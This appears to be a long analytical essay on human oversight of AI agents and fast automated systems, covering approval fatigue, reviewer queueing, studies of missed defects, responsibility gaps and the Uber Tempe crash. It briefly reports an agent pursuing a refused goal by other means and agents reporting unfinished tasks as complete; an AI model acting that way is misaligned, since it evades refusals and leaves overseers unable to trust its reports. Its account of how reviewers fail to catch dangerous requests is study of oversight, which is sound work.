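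Refusing one step may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal another way. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, refused several requests, but the agent continued by other means and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. A refusal should therefore apply to the purpose of the action as well as the command.

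### How many requests one person can review

Suppose a reviewer receives 40 approval requests an hour and needs 90 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing them takes the entire hour, leaving no time for breaks or consulting colleagues. At 60 requests an hour the reviewer has 60 seconds for each, and at 80 only 45, so the standard of review falls even if nobody decides to lower it.

Even 40 an hour is too many if the reviewer keeps to 90 seconds, because requests don't arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random, the average time a request waits before the reviewer opens it is

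**review time × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))**

where *u* is the fraction of the hour that the reviews fill.

| Requests an hour | Fraction of the hour filled | Average wait at 90 seconds per review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 45 seconds |
| 32 | 0.8 | 3 minutes |
| 36 | 0.9 | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 40 | 1.0 | The queue keeps growing |

An agent does no harm by waiting for review, but the wait puts pressure on the reviewer to hurry. Increasing requests from 32 to 36 more than doubles the wait, so a workflow that seemed manageable in testing can develop long delays after a small increase in use.

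Some reviews will need far less than 90 seconds. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 38.6 seconds with the full history. A manager could read those figures as room for 220 reviews an hour, but the 16-second reviewers were the ones who approved more than half of the forbidden requests. (They also had less to read, so haste alone doesn't explain their result.)

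An organisation can add reviewers, slow the agents or send reviewers fewer requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's report that running commands in a sandbox, an isolated area where mistakes can't reach anything important, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent. A similar cut would reduce 40 requests an hour to about 6. The reduction depends on someone configuring the sandbox correctly, which is itself a form of oversight and is easy to neglect.

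### What people approve and what they miss

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if 97 percent of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of them. Testing whether users actually review the requests requires planting one that they should refuse.

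Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each one, replaced a permission prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

The company published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. The company also doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt within the session was randomized, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from fatigue. Still, these weaknesses would have to distort the result enormously for the true figure to be reassuring, given that the measured one is 13.6 percent.

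*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of how people review finished work. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal, and the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 79 percent of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

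Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Skill in Python helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an organisation can't assume that the people who use agents most are its best reviewers.

Participants were more alert after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed openly, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a reviewer's alertness after an incident may fade within a task or two.

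Redesigning how an agent displays its work does not reliably make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) redesigned how a web-browsing agent presents its work and tested the design on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident about the errors they missed. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. In the invoice experiment, most of the improvement came from supplying facts that the ordinary prompt left out, so adding information may be more promising than rearranging what reviewers already have.

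Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate them safely. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. Repeated approvals are evidence that an action is safe only if the reviewers would have refused an unsafe one. Before automating, the organisation can test this by planting unsafe requests and checking whether reviewers refuse them.

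### Where the checking goes

People who stop approving individual steps may still oversee the agent. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among users with 750 sessions of experience. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work by the agent between user messages) that users interrupted rose from 5 percent to around 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

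That is plausible, but users mostly interrupted to get the job done. In 32 percent of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who interrupt for those reasons are paying attention, but usage statistics can't show whether they would notice a harmful command.

Developers may also check the code an agent writes but overlook the actions it takes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review won't reveal that the agent read a password file or deleted data along the way. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve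 actions without close review, and the survey can't explain why. Most respondents said that agents had lightened their workload, though many found supervision mentally demanding. The respondents weren't a representative sample.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) identified four kinds of oversight work among developers: setting controls beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. Removing a checkpoint shifts work from one kind to another. If nobody approves a command before it runs, someone has to set its limits in advance or find and repair any damage later.

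Shi and DiFranzo describe a "reduced-supervision paradox" in which an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but accountability then depends more on whatever replaces that supervision. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, but only 6 clearly showed where checkpoints were placed and 2 showed means of recovery. Even a detailed log is of little help to a user who reads it after an unwanted payment has gone out. The sample wasn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish.

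### Many agents at once

A group of agents can be too fast for anyone to supervise even if each agent works in steps and stops when asked. Eight agents that each request approval five times an hour produce 40 requests, which fill a reviewer's hour at 90 seconds each. Adding a ninth agent cuts the time for each review to 80 seconds, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

The underlying actions come much faster than the requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one user message set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Anthropic's usage study put the median turn at around 45 seconds. At ten actions in 45 seconds, four agents produce nearly one action a second and 40 agents about nine. These rates are rough because they combine a mean and a median from different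 datasets. Four agents is a realistic number, since an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually keeps three or four sessions open. He checks in when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing individual actions when the work touches other teams.

So far this is a problem of volume, which more reviewers could in principle solve. When agents share files, databases or accounts, the problem becomes closer to continuous control. For example, one agent might ask to delete a database table that nothing uses. While the first agent waits for a reviewer to look into the request, a second agent might start storing customer records in that table. The deletion was harmless when the first agent requested it, but by the time the reviewer approves it, it would destroy those records.

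Hossain and colleagues' interface calls for another check if the details of an action change after review. Here the details are the same but the circumstances have changed, so the system also has to confirm that the facts behind the approval still hold. Alternatively, it can lock the table while the request is pending, but then the second agent also has to wait. If the agents share enough resources, one careful review can delay all of them, and the operator will be tempted to remove the lock.

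Problems that spread across several agents are also slow to recognise. Yan and colleagues note that delayed detection can let incidents accumulate before anyone takes over. In several incidents at AI laboratories in 2026, people took days or longer after the first signs of trouble to understand clearly what the agents had done. A checkpoint inside one agent's workflow can't shorten that delay if each request looks acceptable on its own. Someone on the loop has to watch the whole group, and their intervention window opens at the first sign of trouble from any agent.

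## Deciding who answers for decisions nobody could interrupt

A fraudster sends a company an invoice with false bank details. The company's payment agent copies the details into a payment order for €48,000 and stops at a checkpoint, where an accounts clerk glances at the order and approves it. The same afternoon, in the company's warehouse, a worker reaches across a robot arm to free a strap. The arm's AI controller, which issues a command every millisecond, treats the pressure of her forearm as a slipping crate and tightens the arm's grip. Her wrist breaks within a fifth of a second, about the time a person takes to react.

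Both of these hypothetical machines acted on a false reading of what was in front of them. After the payment, people will want to talk to the clerk. Nobody in the warehouse was in the clerk's position, because even a colleague with a hand on the stop button would have been too late.

But other people had a part in each case. A designer built the system, and an approver certified it as fit for use (the clerk only approves single payments). A deployer decided where it would run and with what settings. An operator worked with it day to day, and a supervisor managed the operators.

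| Role | What they could know | What they could change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | How often the agent accepts false details; whether the arm can tell a forearm from a crate | What the approval prompt shows; how hard the arm can grip | Months before |
| Approver | What the tests covered and what they left out | Whether anyone may use the system, and on what conditions | Weeks before |
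| Deployer | How suppliers normally change their details; where people stand in the warehouse | Which payments need a call to the supplier; whether people and the arm share a space | Before the start and at every later review |
| Operator (payment) | Whatever the prompt shows about this order | Whether this payment goes out | While the agent waits |
| Operator (robot) | That the arm has hold of someone | How long it keeps hold | After the injury |
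| Supervisor | How many orders each clerk reviews; which near misses staff have reported | Staffing, training and whether to suspend use | Between shifts |

Only the operator needs two rows, because a checkpoint adds one person who can still change the outcome at the end and leaves everyone else's responsibilities unchanged. That person also relies on the others for information. If the designer's prompt shows a supplier's name and an amount but not that the account number is new, the clerk can stop the payment but has no reason to.

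### Why responsibility moves to earlier decisions

The case for *upstream responsibility*, meaning responsibility held by those who design, approve, configure or deploy a system before it acts, is a short argument:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it.
2. While a fast system is running, nobody has enough of either.
3. Some people had both earlier.
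4. Those people therefore answer for the choices they made then.

The first step is plausible for blame, since it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. It is less plausible for other kinds of responsibility, such as owing the injured worker an explanation or paying her medical bills. Some legal liability doesn't require fault.

The second step is true of a single command but too strong for a whole shift. Suppose the operator saw the arm crush a cardboard box on Monday and the injury happened on Wednesday. Nobody could have interrupted Wednesday's grip, but the operator had two days in which to report the box or switch the arm off. In continuous control, operators therefore keep some responsibility for the warning signs they had time to act on.

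The third step causes the most trouble. In the table, the designer knew the arm and the deployer knew the warehouse, but quite possibly neither knew both. Sometimes the step clearly holds. Before the Iberian blackout, the grid operator and regulators had months to deal with the shortfall in voltage control, but that was a known problem with conventional equipment.

The fourth step rests on an idea that philosophers call tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of the crash, yet we hold him responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. The comparison works well for a deployer who ignored a test report, but less well for one who made a reasonable choice, because the driver had already done something wrong when he got into the car.

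### Machines that nobody can fully predict

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) rejects the third step for machines that learn. He starts with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what a machine will do, so the operator can predict its behavior and take responsibility for using it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

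No manual can describe what a machine will do after it has learned from its surroundings. Matthias gives the example of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, run by software that adapts to the traffic. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the lifts should learn to wait there, then unlearn it afterwards. They learn by trial and error, so the designer has to permit errors. If the lifts strand an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the building's owner did not choose that outcome and the manufacturer could not have predicted it.

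A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which nobody seems to have had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible. Matthias thinks that society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face this gap. He attributes the gap mainly to the machines' learning, but he also mentions speed. A person can't supervise a machine in real time if it works too fast and handles too many variables, as with the computer that controls a nuclear power station. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his position as the view that the less people can control a technology or intervene in it, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible, which covers both causes.

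Speed alone is a weaker reason than learning to worry about a gap in responsibility. A relay may trip in a few hundredths of a second, but an engineer chose the setting that trips it and can look it up. The designer of a fast controller with a fixed program has a fair chance of finding a fault by testing. The gap is more worrying for a fast controller that also behaves in ways its designer can't anticipate, as a neural network may.

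Matthias relies heavily on the fact that nobody could predict the particular event. He dismisses statistics, arguing that a good record for 97 percent of lifts guarantees nothing about the next one. But a deployer needs statistics to decide whether to deploy. If tests show that an arm grips too hard once in a million movements and it makes ten thousand movements a day, the company should expect an incident about every 100 days. It can't know whose wrist will be in the way, but a drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit either. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate matter, even though it is the main issue for upstream responsibility.

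### Control without a person at the controls

If nobody understood both the machine and its surroundings, the organisation may have been able to ensure that somebody did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for *meaningful human control*. The system must respond to relevant human reasons, and people must be able to trace its conduct to someone who understands it and can answer for it. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners used it before anyone had worked out what it required of engineers.

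The *tracking* condition requires the machine's behaviour to follow the relevant facts and human reasons, meaning that it would have acted differently if those had been different. The philosophers illustrate failure with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave the right answers on its photographs, but it was responding to the snow behind the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The warehouse arm has the same fault. It recognises a slipping crate by pressure, so it can mistake something else pressing on it for a crate.

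The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

Neither condition mentions speed, so both can apply to a machine that nobody can interrupt. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft collision-avoidance systems, conventional automation that acts in split-second emergencies. Pilots are normally expected to defer to the system, although they can override it. A pilot's responsibility begins before the flight, when she must check that her equipment will let her do what she ought to do. If she skips the check and later cannot avoid a collision, she may be responsible for it. If she did check and the fault lay in the design, responsibility passes to the designers, who also have a duty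 to give her a system she can check.

The tracing condition can fail even if everyone involved is competent and well-meaning. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. No single person then both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider this a real responsibility gap, and they think closing it takes training and licensing as well as better machines.

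Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that control requires a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures before they launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that control doesn't require someone close to the action, but they doubt that following procedure is enough. In their view, a general would have to judge, among other things, whether the software can tell civilians from fighters in that particular place and whether an enemy could take it over.

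In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro claims that the case for last-minute human control is weakest when the stakes are highest. His example is a white van that may or may not carry explosives. Any rule for attacking such vans trades missed threats against dead civilians, and he argues that doctrine and political accountability should settle that trade-off in advance, because a frightened soldier won't settle it consistently. He still wants people to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. His argument about who should set the acceptable risk is good, but he doesn't show that a system can tell which vans carry explosives, and a badly designed system would repeat the same mistake every time.

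Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control, and is culpable for that reason. The conditions don't specify whose reasons should count. A warehouse arm that responds to the company's wish for speed is tracking the company's reasons, but perhaps not those of the person beside it.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

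After an accident, people often look for someone close to the machine to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when a system she barely controlled fails, which protects the system's reputation and the people behind it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which involved conventional automation. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page newspaper story attributed the accident mainly to human error, and the presidential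 commission later wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish objects that the blame stopped with the operators, though she doesn't deny that they made mistakes. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident, and they had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. The designers had left out the indicator that the operators needed. The operators could act only within the conditions that the managers and designers had created.

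The clerk in accounts could easily become a crumple zone too. Suppose she reviews 40 orders an hour, and the prompt doesn't show that the account number has changed. Her approval puts her name on the payment but gives her little control over it, and if the company values the checkpoint mainly for the name, she is a scapegoat. A phased workflow is therefore not automatically the easier case. An investigator has to ask what the clerk could see and how long she had before blaming her for the approval.

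Blaming someone who acted earlier is no improvement if that person also lacked power. A junior engineer, for example, might have typed in the arm's grip limit from a specification she had no authority to question. She acted months before the accident and her initials are on the file, but she had about as little control as the clerk did.

### Overseeing an agent before it acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a philosophical paper, gives the most detailed account of what people upstream should do when the system is a software agent. *Anticipatory oversight* is exercised before a system acts, by setting its purposes, its limits and the conditions for calling a person.

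Their example is a secretary agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines requests, dozens of times an hour. If she had to approve every action, the agent would save her little work. If she only looked at summary figures, she could miss what matters to her. For example, the agent might decline several meetings in one week, each for a sensible reason such as a clash. Most of the people it turns away would be students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares a great deal about supervising students and would reject this pattern at once, but she couldn't see it by looking at any single refusal.

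Baum and colleagues distinguish near reasons from distant ones. A near reason concerns the action at hand, such as a diary slot that is already full. A distant reason is a plan, a value or a duty that comes with a role, such as the leader's commitment to her students. By watching single actions, the leader can check only the near reasons, so she has to give the agent the distant ones before it starts.

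She does so in what the paper calls a *normative agenda*, which has four kinds of content:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which come first when they conflict;
- the actions, data and contacts it may or may not use;
- the considerations it should weigh when no rule decides the case;
- the conditions under which it must hand the matter to a person.

For the agenda to work, training has to make the agent respond to it, and technical barriers inside and around the agent have to hold when training fails. The leader can't write the whole agenda at the start, because she doesn't yet know everything she will object to. The paper therefore describes a repeating cycle in which she writes the agenda, the agent works under it, and she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

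Inspection can reveal more than errors. When the leader sees whom the agent turned away, she discovers a priority she held but had never written down. She also finds cases where the agenda didn't say which of two considerations should win. Other people can object too, and a student might do so on grounds the leader hadn't thought of. Some inspections happen at the end of a working day, while others look for patterns over months or follow a change in her job.

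The cycle works only if three technical conditions hold. She must be able to express her reasons, including exceptions, and not just a closed list of rules. People must be able to compare the agent's conduct with the agenda, and revisions must reach the agent promptly and reliably. Baum and colleagues suggest that current agents probably don't meet these conditions. They cite a study in which researchers attacked live agents, some of which reported tasks as complete when they weren't. For high-risk uses, they recommend postponing deployment until agents meet the conditions.

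### Answering for harm without being at fault

Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to decide what the leader owes when something goes wrong. Her role gives her a duty to guard against certain harms, as a driver must guard against collisions. Someone who delegates to an agent carries out that duty by keeping a good agenda. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, her responsibility depends on whether her agenda and inspections were good enough for her role, not on whether she foresaw that particular email.

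In this account, being *answerable* means that certain people can demand her reasons. She may reply that the agent did nothing wrong, or that it did but she could not reasonably have known better. She may also show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. Sometimes she can only apologize. Being answerable is separate from being blamed, and she can be blamed only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. The student she failed to supervise is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent took into account.

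*Strict moral answerability* means that she owes this answer even if she did everything right. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which they lack when the harm is unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, had already replied to him by distinguishing the opportunity to act at the critical moment, which she lacked, from the earlier opportunity to take precautions. Someone who sets confidentiality rules is responding to the reasons against leaks, even if the actual leak happens in a way nobody imagined.

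This repairs the weak fourth step for deployers who chose reasonably. They still owe an explanation because they had the earlier opportunity, even though they were not careless. But the repair works partly by asking less of them, and a worker with a broken wrist may want considerably more than an explanation from someone who was not at fault. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question, and say only that their account identifies people to whom she can address a claim.

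| What happened | Who answers, according to Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The agenda was reasonable and the system worked as intended, but harm occurred anyway | The person who set the agenda, without blame |
| The agenda was careless, or nobody inspected the agent's work | The person who set the agenda, who may also deserve blame |
| The agent or its safeguards failed to follow a reasonable agenda | The provider of the system |
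| Several agents or several people in charge were involved | Left open |

### How far this carries over to physical machines

Baum and colleagues write about agents such as the secretary and don't claim to cover systems that control motors and brakes, but their account of responsibility applies well to those systems. A warehouse operator also has a role that obliges it to guard against certain injuries, and had an earlier opportunity to do so. The injured worker has at least as good a claim to an answer as the neglected student. Kiener's reply to Shoemaker may suit continuous control even better, because the earlier opportunity is the only one anyone has in that case.

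The agenda is harder to transfer. An engineer can at least give a language model the sentence "my students come first unless a funder's deadline is at risk". A motor controller works with forces and positions, so the engineer has to turn "don't hurt anyone" into a maximum grip in newtons. That number doesn't record the reasons for the limit and allows no exceptions, so it fails a literal reading of the paper's condition that an agenda should preserve the structure of reasons. A sensible adaptation is to keep the reasons in a document that people maintain and require every limit in the machine to refer to one of them. Anyone who later wants to raise the grip limit can then see that it was set to protect people's wrists.

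Inspection also changes. The secretary's bad pattern took a week to form, and the leader could apologise to the students and reschedule, but the arm can break a bone on its first day. It is therefore unacceptable to discover the basic limits through real operation, and the early rounds of the cycle have to take place in simulation or with nobody in reach. Baum and colleagues mention trial runs in a sandbox, but as an aid rather than a necessity. An inspector also can't read the millions of commands that a fast controller issues in a shift. The inspector needs the peaks and near misses, and someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a peak or a near miss.

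A system that acts too fast to interrupt also has to call a person earlier. The secretary agent can hold a doubtful email until its owner gets back. A robot arm that is already closing on someone can't wait, so its trigger for calling a person has to come before the danger, such as when someone enters the area.

Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person in charge of one or more agents. They exclude cases where an institution is in charge, as in most warehouses, hospitals and power grids. Such an institution therefore needs to decide for itself which of its employees hold the duty, and make sure they can perform it.

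Physical control is easier in one respect, because engineers can measure whether a robot arm ever exceeded its force limit, while no instrument measures whether a week of emails were consistent with a commitment to students.

### Objections to holding people upstream responsible

Unforeseeable behaviour is the most common worry. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a fully automated car factory in which a person only presses the start button. One day a part is missing, so the robots build a makeshift one from what they have and produce a car that nobody designed. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button fully responsible. He also denies that the robots decided anything, because their program allowed them to adapt from the beginning.

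Somebody chose a factory that adapts over one that halts, and that choice made an unapproved car possible, even if this particular car was a surprise. People upstream can answer for foreseeable kinds of failure without foreseeing each instance. It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the kind, because if "something might go wrong" counts as foresight, then everything is foreseeable and the requirement excludes nothing. A reasonable test is whether someone could have used the description to choose a precaution. "The arm may mistake a body part for a crate" passes, since someone could have responded with a force limit or a fence. When no description passes, nobody should be blamed, and the most that anyone owes is the answer that Baum and colleagues describe.

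A second worry is *moral luck*, which arises when our judgements of people depend on outcomes they didn't control. Suppose two companies buy the same arm and choose the same settings, but only one of them injures somebody. Baum and colleagues accept that their account doesn't remove luck. The leader no longer depends on the agent happening to behave well in one case, but she does depend on her agenda happening to cover the cases that come up. They reply that bad luck doesn't put her at fault, because she can still offer an excuse. But in practice, only the unlucky company will have to answer to anyone. If investigators and insurers also examined near misses, the lucky company would have to defend the same settings.

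Anticipatory oversight can also create an illusion of control. A company can write an agenda, hold inspections on schedule and file the minutes without changing what the machine does. Baum and colleagues admit that nothing in their framework prevents this, and claim only that it makes the pretence easier to spot. The tracking condition offers a practical test of whether the documents control the machine. If they do, changing the agenda should change the machine's behaviour. An auditor can tighten a limit without telling the operators and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

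If a designer, an approver and a deployer all contributed to an injury, each can blame the others. Baum and colleagues answer that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's, so two people can each owe a full account of the same injury. That seems right for explanations, though money does have to be divided. Their view also leaves the worker with several people to ask and no guidance on whom to ask first, which they consider a manageable administrative problem. Santoro adds that the military already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intent, and he would apply the same scale to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who followed the protocols would then be judged differently from one who hid a known fault.

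Designers may also object that they can't know local conditions. The maker of the arm, for example, has never seen the strap that jams every afternoon. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of the pilot, whoever puts a system to use must check that it suits the place, and the designer must make that check possible. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) recommends defining in advance the situations in which a system should operate, as distinct from those in which it technically can. The maker can then state its assumptions, such as that nobody reaches across the arm, and the deployer can check whether they hold. A maker that doesn't disclose its assumptions can't fairly blame the deployer for violating them.

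The last objection is that some responsibility gaps are real and we should accept them. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He says nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He doesn't recommend treating all learning machines this way, because he thinks the wider gap threatens both morality and law. But the example shows that people can live with a loss that is nobody's fault, and that searching for someone to blame can itself be unjust.

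This view is right about blame, but it is wrong if it excuses people from explaining their decisions. The Mars vehicle injured nobody, and the people who took the risk bore the loss. The warehouse worker didn't choose the arm and doesn't share in the savings. Even if nobody deserves blame for her wrist injury, the company could still owe her the reasons for the grip limit, payment of her costs and a change to the arm. Accepting a responsibility gap before anyone has looked for avoidable mistakes also rewards organisations for not knowing what their machines do.

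### Assigning duties before deployment

Disputes about who should answer are much easier to settle before an accident than after one. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match that person's ability and authority to control the system. An organisation can turn this into a procedure:

1. List the ways the system could cause serious harm, including by working exactly as intended.
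2. For each one, work out whether a person could intervene in time. If not, cross the operator off as the safeguard against that harm.
3. List the earlier choices that would prevent or reduce it, such as the grip limit or a fence.
4. Give each choice to a named person, with a deputy. A department can't answer a question.
5. Ask what that person needs to know, and name whoever has to supply it.
6. Ask what that person can do without permission, and whether using this power would damage their career.
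7. If the information or the power is missing, provide it or give the duty to someone who has it.
8. Rehearse an accident. Read out an invented report and ask each person what they would say to the victim.

For the warehouse arm, part of the result might look like this:

| Duty | Who holds it | Information needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the grip limit and record the reason for it | The maker's safety engineer | Tests on imitation limbs as well as crates | To delay the release |
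| Certify the arm for work near people | The approver | All test results, including failures | To refuse, or to require a fence |
| Keep people out of reach, or show that contact is harmless | The warehouse manager | The maker's assumptions; how staff really move | To change the layout and reduce output |
| Report odd movements and stop the arm when they occur | The operator on shift | What normal movement looks like | To stop it without having to justify the lost time |
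| Review near misses every week | The shift supervisor | Peak forces and staff reports | To suspend use until someone has explained them |

The operator's duty covers only what an operator can do. "Prevent collisions" would be a bad entry in that row, because it requires reacting faster than any human can. The payment agent needs a similar table with an added row for the clerk. The clerk's duty is to refuse suspicious payments, so the clerk must be given the account history and enough time to read it.

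Organisations will probably find the sixth step hardest. A warehouse manager has the formal power to slow the arm down, but has a good reason not to if their bonus depends on the number of crates loaded. In that case, a second person who doesn't share the bonus should be able to order the slowdown.

The assignments also go out of date when people change jobs, software updates alter what the arm does, or the warehouse starts to handle a new kind of crate. Someone should review the list after each such change, and nobody should leave a post until a successor has accepted its duties. If the organisation can't find someone with both the information and the power to prevent a particular serious harm, the system isn't ready to run.

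## Who the law holds responsible

An organisation can decide in advance who has which duty, but after an accident, prosecutors, juries and regulators apply their own rules. Criminal cases tend to focus on the last person who could have acted. Some newer rules name a responsible company before anyone switches the machine on.

### The test-car death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, whose AI software used lidar (laser ranging), radar and cameras to classify objects and predict where they would go. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which the US National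 Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compiled partly from the car's recorded data and video.

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
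| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began to hold back its braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looked up at the road |
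| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver took over | Began to steer |

The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, so it couldn't work out that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

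Once the system detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking. Uber had added this delay, which it called *action suppression*, because it feared that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. The software could use the second to check the hazard, and the driver could use it to take over, but the system didn't alert her when the second began. After that second, the car would brake hard only if braking at its permitted maximum could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

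By rough calculation, the car was 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Instant full braking might therefore just have prevented the collision, and even imperfect braking would have made the impact much slower. But Uber had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, at which the car needed about 27 metres to stop, so the system treated the collision as unavoidable. The car was still travelling at 63 km/h when it hit Herzberg.

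The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that warns the driver and brakes for pedestrians. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two incompatible, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and cutting the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three. (The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had a reputation to protect.)

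The driver looked down 0.4 seconds before the radar first detected Herzberg and kept looking down for five seconds. Over the trip, she looked at the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, which Uber had done too little to counter. The company had also stopped putting a second employee in its test cars.

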